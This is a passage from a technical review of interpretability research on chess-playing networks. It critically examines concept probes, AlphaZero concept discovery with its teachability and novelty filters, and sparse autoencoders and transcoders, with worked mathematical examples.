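Their third control, which gave each position a random number as its label, is less useful. The probes scored zero on the test set, but no probe could have predicted new random numbers. A better control would assign a random label to each combination of the two kings' squares and reuse it whenever that combination occurs. The label would have no meaning in chess, but a sufficiently flexible probe could learn it and apply it to the test games. A high score would be a warning that the probe can learn arbitrary rules.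 Scrambling the chessboard, as in the Hex experiment, would work less well because it would produce impossible positions with pawns on the first row.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson ran a more demanding test on Stockfish 15.1. They trained six versions of its network, each without any positions that contained a particular concept. Each version played 9,000 games against the normal network, and they used the loss of strength to measure the concept's importance. They then used a million positions from Lichess to compare how well probes could read the concept from each network.

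| Concept removed from training | Elo points lost | Effect on probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 | Notable drop |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 | Notable drop |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 | Little change |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 | Little change |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 6.7 | Little change |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 | Little change |

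In the last four cases, the probe could read the concept about equally well from a network whose training had never included it. The network only had to preserve enough information about the pieces for the probe to compute the concept itself. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept in training. Accuracy is also a poor measure of importance. In the normal network, the probes read the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, though removing the bishop pair lowered Elo by twice as much as removing the knight pair.

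The drop in accuracy after removing a concept predicted the concept's importance better than accuracy alone. When the probe was a small neural network, the drop had a correlation of 0.92 with the Elo loss, compared with 0.73 for accuracy, but six concepts are too few to establish that difference. Pálsson and Björnsson also found that subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not help predict importance. That baseline is still useful for testing whether training made a concept easier to read.

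### Do the labels measure the right thing?

Stockfish 8's labels include its programmers' judgement of how much each feature is worth. A low score for "king safety" could mean that the network takes no account of the king's safety or that it evaluates it differently from Stockfish's formula. The comparison of Stockfish's two evaluations suggests that the second explanation is a real possibility. Even seemingly objective labels depend on choices. For example, McGrath and colleagues count a knight as forking if it attacks two more valuable pieces and isn't pinned, even if the opponent can capture it.

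Probes predicted queen captures and mate threats well, but their score for Stockfish's combined threat formula was relatively low. The network therefore computes some threats, although it may weigh them differently from Stockfish. Splitting a complex label into simple facts reveals such disagreements. For concepts that cannot be split, researchers could compare labels from several engines and from strong players. A result that holds for only one set of labels probably reflects how that set defines the concept.

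### Could the probe be reading a related concept?

Concepts that occur together are easy to confuse, and testing on new games does not help if they also occur together there. For example, McGrath and colleagues measured which pieces tended to be present when individual activations were high. One activation in the first layer responded to pieces on d3, e3 and f3, but also appeared to respond to rooks on a1 and a8. The first layer combines only nearby squares, so the activation could not have detected the rooks. The d3, e3 and f3 pattern occurs mainly in openings, when the rooks are usually still in the corners.

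To control for this, a researcher can first predict the concept from simple facts such as material and game phase, then measure what the activations add. If the simple facts alone give r₀² and adding the activations gives r₁², the share of the remaining variation that the activations explain is

(r₁² − r₀²) / (1 − r₀²)

Suppose a probe for king safety scores 0.60 using the activations, material and game phase together, but 0.36 using only material and game phase. The activations then explain 0.24 of the remaining 0.64, or 37.5%. Researchers can also use matched examples, as in the Hex study. Neither method can rule out a related concept that the researcher hasn't thought of. Nor can either show whether the network uses the information, because testing that requires changing the activations.

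### What about the unexplained variation?

Most probes leave part of the concept unexplained. Label noise is seldom the reason, because a program usually computes the labels from the position alone. However, McGrath and colleagues used some labels that record whether a capture on a given square happened on the next move. These depend on the player's choice, so even perfect knowledge of the position could not always predict them.

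Part of the missing variation may be in the layer in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Pálsson and Björnsson showed that this can happen using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and recovered the original with 99.7% accuracy. As the autoencoder trained, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the reconstruction still contained this information. A small neural network used as a probe detected the queen more reliably.

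This affects how to interpret concepts that seem to disappear in deeper layers, as threats do in AlphaZero, and the decline that Lomasov and colleagues found in a transformer. The network may have discarded the concept or stored it in a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum. To distinguish these possibilities, one can refit the probe with a weaker penalty and then try a small neural network. If the more flexible probe succeeds, the information is still present. But that probe can do more of the computation itself, so it needs its own baseline trained on the raw input.

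## Finding new concepts by comparing chosen and rejected lines of play

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already defined. To search without human labels, Schut and colleagues compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. The choice may depend on a concept, and that concept may appear as a direction in the activations. This procedure produces far more directions than anyone could study, and many are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied one filter for usefulness and another for novelty.

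### From search tree to concept vector

They searched for new concepts in the positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. To find one concept vector:

1. Run the tree search from a starting position x₀.
2. Take the line that the search prefers, x₁⁺, x₂⁺ and so on, to a depth of T plies.
3. Take a line from the same search tree that has a lower value estimate or fewer visits, x₁⁻, x₂⁻ and so on.
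4. Run the network on every position in both lines and save the activations of one layer, z⁺ₜ for the chosen line at depth t and z⁻ₜ for the rejected one.
5. Find the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which McGrath and colleagues also used as the penalty in their probes. Minimising it again favours vectors with few non-zero entries, which is how Schut and colleagues implement their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

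The inequality suits plans that increase something, such as the activity of the pieces. Other plans avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, and chess players call this prophylaxis. For these plans, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality:

v · z⁺ₜ ≤ v · z⁻ₜ

A high score now corresponds to what goes wrong in the rejected line. The method excludes pairs of lines with similar value estimates and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between two about equally good lines may be arbitrary.

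The two versions are mathematically equivalent. If v solves the first, then −v solves the second and has the same norm. A vector for "my king is safe" in one version becomes a vector for "my king is in danger" in the other. The optimisation therefore cannot show whether AlphaZero was pursuing an aim or preventing a threat, and only the positions can suggest an answer.

Both positions in each comparison are at the same depth, so the same player is to move in both. But the player to move alternates with depth, and the point of view of AlphaZero's input alternates too. A direction for "my king is safe" would describe White's king at one depth and Black's at the next, and a good plan for White would not normally make both kings safer. For concepts that concern only the side carrying out the plan, Schut and colleagues therefore apply the inequality at every second depth.

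A single rejected line leaves many possible vectors, including some that mix unrelated ideas. Schut and colleagues therefore add rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line later, after one move, two moves and so on. They stop five plies before the end so that even the last rejected line is long enough to compare. If the chosen line has ten plies and there is one rejected line at each of the first five branching points, the rejected lines differ from the chosen one in 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 positions, which gives 40 comparisons.

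### What rules out the zero vector?

As printed, the problem's best solution is always the zero vector, which represents no concept. Setting every entry of v to zero makes both sides of each inequality zero, so all the constraints hold, and the norm is also zero, the smallest possible value.

Some extra condition must have excluded v = 0 in practice, but Schut and colleagues do not state one in their preprint or its appendix. They mention no minimum gap between the two scores, no fixed length for v and no requirement that v be nonzero. The journal article gives the same inequality, also without a minimum gap.

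The usual remedy is to require a gap of at least 1:

v · (z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ) ≥ 1

The number 1 is arbitrary, because doubling it doubles every entry of the solution and leaves the direction unchanged. The margin can apply only after the two lines separate, because before that point the positions are identical and any vector gives them the same score.

Suppose a layer has three numbers, and the differences between the chosen and rejected activations are (2, 0, 1) at the first depth and (2, 1, −1) at the second. The constraints are

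2v₁ + v₃ ≥ 1

2v₁ + v₂ − v₃ ≥ 1

The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives both comparisons a gap of exactly 1. No vector with a smaller L1 norm works. Adding the two constraints gives 4v₁ + v₂ ≥ 2, and the left side is at most four times the L1 norm, so the norm must be at least 0.5.

The first activation separates the lines at both depths, so the solution uses it alone. The third helps at the first depth but hurts at the second. Minimising the vector's Euclidean length instead would give about (0.48, 0.10, 0.05), which uses all three activations and is harder to interpret.

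Sparsity favours activations with large numerical values. If the network stored the first activation on a scale ten times smaller, the differences would be (0.2, 0, 1) and (0.2, 1, −1), and the solution would change to (0, 2, 1). The network could make up for the smaller scale with larger weights in the next layer and play the same moves, but a researcher would report a concept that involves the second and third activations instead of the first. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation before fitting would remove this dependence on scale.

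### What a solution can and cannot show

At layer 19, the vector v has 16,384 entries. With only 40 comparisons, some vector will almost always satisfy every constraint, even after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected positions in half of the comparisons. Such a vector needs at most 40 non-zero entries. Finding one is therefore not evidence of a concept, and it has to be tested on positions that weren't used to fit it.

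Even a vector that works on new positions may mainly represent who is winning, because every pair contrasts a clearly better line with a worse one. A researcher could check for this by predicting each position's concept score from the value head's output. If the prediction is nearly perfect, the vector adds little to the engine's evaluation.

The requirement that the chosen line score higher at every depth excludes some real concepts. If a player sacrifices a rook to win the queen four plies later, the plan's purpose is to gain material, but the player has less material in the meantime, so a vector for material would violate this requirement. A plan may also combine several ideas in sequence, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they look for a single concept to explain each plan.

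### Testing the method on labelled concepts

Before using the method to find unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tried it on known ones. They fitted vectors to part of the labelled data and measured the share of constraints that held on the rest. At layer 19, the share was 0.99 for the presence of pieces, 0.92 for the themes of the Strategic Test Suite and 0.76 for Stockfish's concepts.

A random direction would satisfy about half of the constraints, because −v reverses v's ranking of any two positions with different scores. The result for Stockfish's concepts is thus only about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Ties can inflate the result, because a constraint also holds when the two scores are equal, as they are when the few activations that v uses are zero in both positions. The zero vector would therefore score 1.00 on every concept. Counting ties as half correct would give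 a fairer score.

The result for pieces mainly confirms that the solver works, because the network's input already encodes which pieces are on the board. The strategic themes are a better test, since their vectors also came from chosen and rejected lines. Each vector has 16,384 entries but was fitted to at most 90 positions for a theme and fewer than 200 for a piece. So few positions can be enough because minimizing the L1 norm favors vectors with few nonzero entries, and because each line of play supplies several constraints.

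Even the test on strategic themes was easier than finding a new concept, because human experts had already grouped the positions by theme and the solver could look for what they had in common. In the search for new concepts, all the constraints come from one starting position, and nobody knows in advance which other positions belong with it. The theme test shows that the network has usable directions for some plans, but it doesn't show that one plan is enough to find them.

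### Collecting prototypes

To find other examples of a concept, Schut and colleagues run the search on each position in a collection and extract a chosen and a rejected line. They keep the position as a prototype if

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

This is the same condition used to find the vector. A prototype is therefore a position in which AlphaZero's plan, compared with an alternative, moves the activations in the direction of the concept at every step. The starting position alone may look ordinary.

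Some positions will pass by chance. If the ten comparisons in a line were independent, a meaningless direction would satisfy all of them in one of every 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positions, or about four times in a collection of 4,000. But successive positions are similar, so a direction that favours the chosen line at one depth will often favour it at the next. The number of accidental prototypes could be much higher, up to half the collection if all ten comparisons always gave the same result. Schut and colleagues use teaching to distinguish prototypes that share an idea from those that merely passed the test.

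### The teachability filter

Schut and colleagues call a concept teachable if they can transfer it to another AI agent. The teacher is the final AlphaZero network. The student is an earlier checkpoint, because a network without any training would have to learn the rest of chess as well. To find a student that does not know the concept, they measure how often the two policy heads prefer the same move:

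overlap = (number of test prototypes with the same preferred move) / (number of test prototypes)

They choose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. They then divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set and adjust the student to minimise

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's move probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. After training, Schut and colleagues measure the overlap on the test prototypes again.

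Almost any lesson from a much stronger player should help a weak one, so the researchers trained a second student for comparison, using the same teacher but random positions from AlphaZero's games. They tested both students on prototypes of the concept and on random positions. For the concepts they present, they used the checkpoint from 16,000 training steps.

The student trained on prototypes improved faster on new prototypes than the student trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small training set, the prototype-trained student agreed with the teacher as often as a version of AlphaZero with between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. That comparison overstates how much the prototypes help, because the student could copy the finished network's moves, while a network in self-play has to discover them.

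More surprisingly, the student trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the student trained on random positions. If the prototypes taught only one specific idea, they should have prepared the student poorly for random positions. They may be more instructive in general, perhaps because the student had more to learn from them. The experiment shows that prototypes are good training material, but not that each set contains its own concept.

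A stricter test would train one student on prototypes of concept A and another on prototypes of concept B, with equal initial overlap, and test both students on both sets. Each student should do best on the concept it was trained on. Schut and colleagues write that testing on unseen prototypes rules out memorisation, but their random split can put positions from the same game in both the training and test sets.

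This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing a student. They do not explain why the rule excluded so many. A very early network should disagree with the final one almost everywhere, so nearly every concept should have a checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. Perhaps they considered only checkpoints that had already learned basic chess. If so, for most of the rejected concepts, even the weakest acceptable student found more than a fifth of the moves. Some of those concepts may still be teachable, so the 97.6% figure is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can be transferred.

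The preprint also gives conflicting details that would matter to anyone repeating the work. It reports the split between training and test data as both 80/20 and 90/10, and the number of training passes as both 50 and 5.

### The novelty filter

Schut and colleagues tested for novelty by checking whether a concept vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. They did not want to ask people whether each concept was new, because any description in words resembles ideas that people already have words for.

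They run positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the AlphaZero network. For each archive, they stack the activations of one layer into a table Z, with one row per position and one column per activation. They then apply singular value decomposition, which writes the table as

Z = UΣVᵀ

and provides a list of perpendicular directions of length 1. The first direction accounts for as much of the activations as any single direction can, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Write h₁, h₂, ... for the directions from human games and a₁, a₂, ... for those from AlphaZero's. The novelty score of a concept vector v is

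Nₖ = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

where both sums run from i = 1 to k. The first term is the error that remains after the best possible reconstruction of v from the first k human directions, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reconstruct the concept better.

The journal article takes the directions from the columns of U. With one row per position in the matrix, those columns have one entry per position, so they cannot reconstruct a vector with one entry per activation. The columns of V have the right length, so U is probably a notation error.

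Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the formula simplifies to

Nₖ = Σ (v · aᵢ)² − Σ (v · hᵢ)²

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). With k = 1, the error is 0.64 using the human direction and 0.36 using AlphaZero's, so the score is 0.28. With k = 2, the directions from either archive are enough to reconstruct any vector in this two-dimensional layer, so the score is zero.

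Using all available directions would favour whichever archive has more of them, so Schut and colleagues use the same number, k, from each. They try many values of k and accept a concept only if AlphaZero's error is smaller at every value. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

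Nearly three-quarters of the concepts that reached the novelty filter passed it. This is limited evidence of new knowledge, because the vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games. The sparse solution uses activations that vary in those positions, and the same activations are likely to feature in AlphaZero's main directions. A simple control would be to divide AlphaZero's games into two groups with different openings, find concept vectors in one group and compute their novelty relative to the other. Because AlphaZero played both groups of games, the scores could not reflect a difference in knowledge. If most vectors still passed, the filter would mainly be detecting which games a vector came from.

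### Does AlphaZero's higher rank show new knowledge?

Schut and colleagues also used the tables of activations to decide which layers to search. They treated a table's rank, the number of independent directions needed to describe all its rows, as a rough indication of the number of concepts. They used 17,184 positions for each archive.

| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
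|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The network's activations on AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than its activations on human games, by 412 (about 5%) at layer 19 and by 227 at layer 23, which is in the policy head. Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in these two layers. They present the gap in rank as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack.

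They argue against two other explanations. If AlphaZero's games contained more types of position because they are longer than human games, the rank of the input should also be higher, but it is slightly lower. The number of positions did not limit the rank, because there are 17,184 positions and only 16,384 activations in the largest layers.

Neither argument is convincing, because two archives can have the same input rank even if one contains more varied positions. Let a and b be two facts about the board, each either 0 or 1, and let a layer output the three numbers a, b and ReLU(a + b − 1). The third is 1 only when both facts are true. Suppose the human archive contains positions where (a, b) is (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the engine archive also contains (1, 1). The input has rank 2 in both archives, but the layer's output has rank 2 in the first and 3 in the second. The network and the knowledge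 it encodes are the same in both cases. The higher rank comes entirely from a combination of facts that never occurs in the human positions.

The input ranks are also suspiciously low. A single board allows at most 736 combinations of piece and square: 96 for pawns, which cannot stand on the first or last row, and 640 for the other pieces. The observed ranks are just below 736, even though AlphaZero's input contains eight boards, which should add many more independent directions. Perhaps the sampled positions had no real move history. Alternatively, the differences between successive boards may have fallen below the small cut-off a computer uses when counting directions to find the rank. If the history was missing, both archives were close to the maximum for one board, so the input rank could hardly have revealed a difference in variety.

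A sample with more positions than activations can reach the maximum rank, but it may still miss rare activations. An activation that is non-zero in one position in 10,000 will be absent from about 18% of samples of 17,184 positions, and will then add nothing to the rank. If the same activation is non-zero in one position in 2,000 in another archive, a sample of that size will almost always include it. The rank can therefore differ because some situations occur more often in one archive than in the other, even if both players understand those situations equally well. Plotting the rank against the number of positions would show whether the rank had stopped rising.

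If Schut and colleagues took the AlphaZero positions from the 1,308 games they used elsewhere, they took about 13 per game. Positions from the same game are similar, which should lower AlphaZero's rank, so a sample with one position per game might show a larger gap between the AlphaZero and human samples. The gap they found already means that at least 412 independent directions in AlphaZero's activations at layer 19 have no counterpart in the human sample.

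Human games may also contain directions that AlphaZero's games lack. A researcher could check by combining the two tables and computing the rank of the result. Subtracting the human rank from the combined rank gives the number of directions that only AlphaZero's games add, and subtracting AlphaZero's rank gives the number that only human games add. Comparing two separate samples of grandmaster games in the same way would provide a baseline, since each will contain some directions that the other lacks.

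An even simpler test would be to measure the rank for games played by beginners or with random moves. Such games reach many positions that strong players avoid. If their rank exceeded AlphaZero's, that would show that a high rank does not indicate superior knowledge. Matching the archives by opening, material and move number would then show how much of the original 5% is due to the mix of positions. Outside researchers could do this for Leela, to which Poupart has extended the study of dynamic concepts.

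For now, the simpler explanation of the gap is that the sampled positions differ. AlphaZero and grandmasters play differently, so their games produce different activations when run through the same network. The rank comparison does not show whether AlphaZero has also learned something that grandmasters don't know.

The individual plans are more suggestive but raise a similar difficulty. In one prototype, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provoking Black's pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3, where a grandmaster would have put it immediately. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, points out that White is better in that line with Black's pawn on h6 but much worse with it on h7. The post argues that people often know the relevant idea but reject the move because they miss something in the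 variations, in which case AlphaZero's advantage would be better calculation.

Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is an old idea. Their term "superhuman knowledge" covers new ways of reasoning with existing ideas as well as entirely new ideas, so a plan made of familiar parts can qualify. Their experiment with student networks also provides some evidence that calculation alone doesn't explain AlphaZero's moves. After training, the students chose more of these moves even though they had no search, so a network can learn to prefer them without working out the variations each time.

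## Breaking activations into sparse features

Schut and colleagues' method produces one vector at a time, and each vector reflects the position it came from. Researchers can instead look for a dictionary of directions that accounts for a layer's activations in millions of positions. If each activation can be described with only a few of these directions, they may correspond to ideas that a person can recognise.

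### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each number in an activation is called a neuron, and looking at the positions in which a single neuron is high rarely shows what it represents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies language models, gives two reasons. Neurons are seldom zero, so no clear boundary separates the positions where a neuron matters from those where it doesn't. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things.

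A network may have to store more facts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with only two neurons needs to represent forks, pins and open files. It can give each a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

fork = (1, 0)

pin = (−0.5, 0.87)

open file = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is positive for forks and negative for pins and open files, so no single chess idea describes it. One can still recover the facts by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and replacing negative results with zero. A position with only a fork gets the scores 1, 0 and 0. If the position has a fork and a pin, the activation is the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three facts are true, the directions cancel out and the activation contains no information about them. This kind of storage, known as superposition, therefore works only if the facts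 rarely occur together.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of a larger one, which stays unchanged. An encoder turns each activation x into a long list of feature activations f, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list. The standard form, as given by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, is

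f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that feature in x. The terms b_e and b_d are constants. In the example above, the three directions would be the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d, and a lone fork would give f = (1, 0, 0) and a perfect reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖f‖₁

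The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty again, now applied to the feature activations instead of a probe's weights. A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

The autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every direction. Karvonen and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1, while Poupart multiplies each feature activation by the length of its direction.

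The penalty also makes active features too small. If the correct amount of a feature is a, and the loss uses the squared error, as Poupart's does, the best value of f minimises (a − f)² + λf. This gives f = a − λ/2, so the penalty shrinks the feature by λ/2 however large it is. Karvonen and colleagues found that this effect shrank reconstructions by about 2% for chess but about 20% for Othello. They also tested a penalty that sums fᵖ instead of f and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, every active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty, which therefore comes closer to counting the active features.

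Some features are useless, either because they are dead and almost never activate, or because they are over-active and activate so often that their examples have little in common. Poupart set the limits at 0.1% and 10% of samples. These limits suit some chess concepts badly. Each sample is a single square, so a feature that marks one square in 5% of positions would be active in 0.05/64, or about 0.08%, of samples and would count as dead. A feature for "endgame" could be active on all 64 squares in a third of positions and would count as over-active. Such features are worth inspecting before discarding them.

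### A benchmark with known answers

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues used chess to test whether they do, because a program can compute which facts about a position are true. They studied an eight-layer language model trained on the moves of 16 million Lichess games. The model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board from its activations. The researchers trained over 500 autoencoders on the sixth layer's output, a vector of 512 numbers, using dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 features.

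They compared features with facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". A feature's precision P is the share of its activations for which the fact is true. Its recall R is the share of positions with the fact in which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The first measure, coverage, is the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for a fact, averaged over all facts. The second, board reconstruction, uses many features together. The researchers took 1,000 games and found every feature with a precision of at least 95% for some fact. In 1,000 other games, they marked a fact as true whenever one of that fact's high-precision features was active, then compared the resulting board with the real one. A feature for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" has high precision for both facts but low recall, so it contributes to board reconstruction but adds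 little to coverage.

The table gives the results for the 768 combinations of piece and square.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A second table in the paper gives the best autoencoder scores as only 0.41 and 0.67, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both sets of figures show that the autoencoders miss information that the probes can find in the activations.

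Scores for more strategic facts vary widely. The next table shows the F1 score of a linear probe and of the best single feature.

| Fact about the player to move | Probe, trained network | Best feature, trained network | Best feature, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
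| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Has the bishop pair | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The last two rows show why the untrained network is a useful baseline. A feature that is active in every position has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share p of positions in which the fact is true, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). If a player can give check in 35% of positions, such a feature scores 0.52 without containing any information about the board. A score of 0.54 on the trained network is therefore not evidence of a feature for giving check. Even an untrained network's activations contain some information about the bishop pair, because they reflect how much text the network has processed, and the bishop pair becomes rarer as the game goes on.

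Karvonen and colleagues removed a similar shortcut from the scores in the first table by ignoring pieces on their starting squares. When they counted these pieces, an autoencoder on the first layer scored 0.52 for board reconstruction instead of 0.01, because the length of the game so far is enough to guess much of an early position.

On the benchmark, dictionaries with 8,192 features matched the facts better than those with 4,096. The two sizes did equally well on the usual measures, which are the number of active features and how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. But neither benchmark score counts features outside the researchers' list of facts.

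Labels can also help researchers choose which features to alter. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when it imitates weak players but finds the best move when it imitates strong ones. They trained an autoencoder on Maia-2, used computed labels to find the features most closely associated with each concept, and amplified those features. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%. The selected features can therefore influence which move Maia-2 chooses, although the researchers needed human concepts to find them.

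### Separating good lines from bad ones

Poupart wanted to find features of plans without using labels. His contrastive sparse autoencoder receives the activation of a starting position s₀ together with that of a later position, from either a good line or a bad one:

h⁺ = [h(s₀), h(sₜ⁺)]

h⁻ = [h(s₀), h(sₜ⁻)]

The dictionary has 2,048 features in two groups. The shared features c should describe what the two inputs have in common, which is mainly the starting position. The differentiating features d should describe how the lines differ. To encourage this division, Poupart added a contrastive loss:

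‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first term is zero if the shared features have the same values for both lines, and the second is zero if no differentiating feature is active for both. Poupart also trained the shared features to reconstruct the starting position on their own, and the differentiating features to let a linear probe recognise the good line.

As a sanity check, Poupart trained new probes to tell good lines from bad ones. They had an F1 score of 0.537 with the shared features, 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.578 with both. He writes that the shared features did better than the differentiating ones, but their score was lower.

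If the division had worked, the shared features would have been useless for this task, because the loss pushes them towards identical values for the two lines. The differentiating features should have done well, because they were trained for it. If half of the tested lines were good, Poupart's precision and recall figures imply that the probes were about 54% accurate with the shared features and 57% with the differentiating ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Being in the differentiating group is therefore hardly any evidence that a feature represents a reason to prefer one plan over another.

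One reason may be that the contrastive loss rewards any difference between the lines. If a knight goes to f3 in one line and to d2 in the other, features for those squares satisfy the loss perfectly, whichever move is better. The lines may also have been too similar in quality. Poupart took them from the network's output without a tree search, and drew the bad ones from the moves left after he excluded the best, some of which were probably about as good. Finally, the features describe one square at a time, and a single square may carry little information about the quality of a whole line.

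A probe on the original activations would help choose between these explanations. If it also reached only 57%, the autoencoder would not be the cause. If it did much better, the autoencoder would have lost the relevant information, which is possible because its reconstructions account for only 81% of the variation in the activations. The autoencoder's representation is also not especially sparse, with an average of 73 active features for activations of 256 numbers.

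### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. For that, researchers use transcoders. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder receives the MLP's input x and predicts its output. The version in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* is

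z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. This directly limits the number of active features, so the transcoder needs no L1 penalty and avoids the shrinkage that penalty causes. Each feature works like a rule that adds a certain direction to the output when the input contains a certain pattern.

Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. Its features can contribute to the output of later MLPs as well as the one in their own layer. The prediction for layer j is

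ŷⱼ = Σ (W_{i→j} aᵢ + b_{i→j})

where the sum runs over the layers i up to and including j, and aᵢ contains the feature activations in layer i. A concept that affects several layers can therefore have one feature instead of a copy in each. In practice, this transcoder covers only the fourth and fifth layers, because training it on more would have taken too much computing power and these layers seemed the easiest to interpret.

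Each token in Maia-3 is a square, so every feature activation has a location on the board. One feature marks a square to which the player can advance a pawn to attack a bishop. Another marks an enemy bishop or knight that is on the edge of the board and pinned to a rook. Either label would be hard to guess from a list of positions without knowing which square was active.

Monroe and colleagues tried to label the first 20 features of each layer. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample and more informative than a few chosen examples. They describe 38 of the 40, calling six of these uninterpretable and one only partly interpretable. Two other labels combine unrelated ideas, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". The remaining 29, about three-quarters, have a single clear label. One of the 29 marks a square for a knight in Queen's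 Gambit structures. The transcoder was trained on Lichess blitz games, and training on games with other openings might not have produced this feature.

The features may also be less sparse than they sound. Monroe and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.90 without defining it. If this means that 90% of features are inactive on a typical square, one in ten is active. In the transcoders for BT4, only about one in 546 is active (30 out of 16,384).

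### Sparse attention

Transcoders leave out attention, so they cannot show how information gets from one square to another. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* adds a sparse substitute for each attention part of BT4, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). An ordinary attention head moves a whole list of numbers between squares, while a Lorsa feature moves a single number. Its activation on square i is

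zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here w · xⱼ is the number the feature computes from square j, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from square i to square j. The feature then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by zᵢ, to square i. Because zᵢ is a sum over squares, it can be split into a contribution from each square. If a feature is active on h7 and almost all of its activation comes from a bishop on d3, the feature probably carries information about that bishop.

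Each of BT4's 15 layers has 16,384 transcoder features and as many Lorsa features, for a total of 491,520. The researchers trained the transcoders and Lorsa modules on positions from Lichess games. These replacements account for more than 60% of the variation in the output of every part they replace, but the share is noticeably lower for attention in the middle layers. A concept in the unexplained remainder would not appear among the features.

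Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, judged how consistent the examples of each feature were on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The players did not see which squares the Lorsa features drew on, which may have lowered that score. The large gap between transcoder features and neurons shows that the features are easier to recognise, although the paper does not state how many features the players judged. The ratings do not test whether the features were named correctly.

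### Choosing a name and testing it

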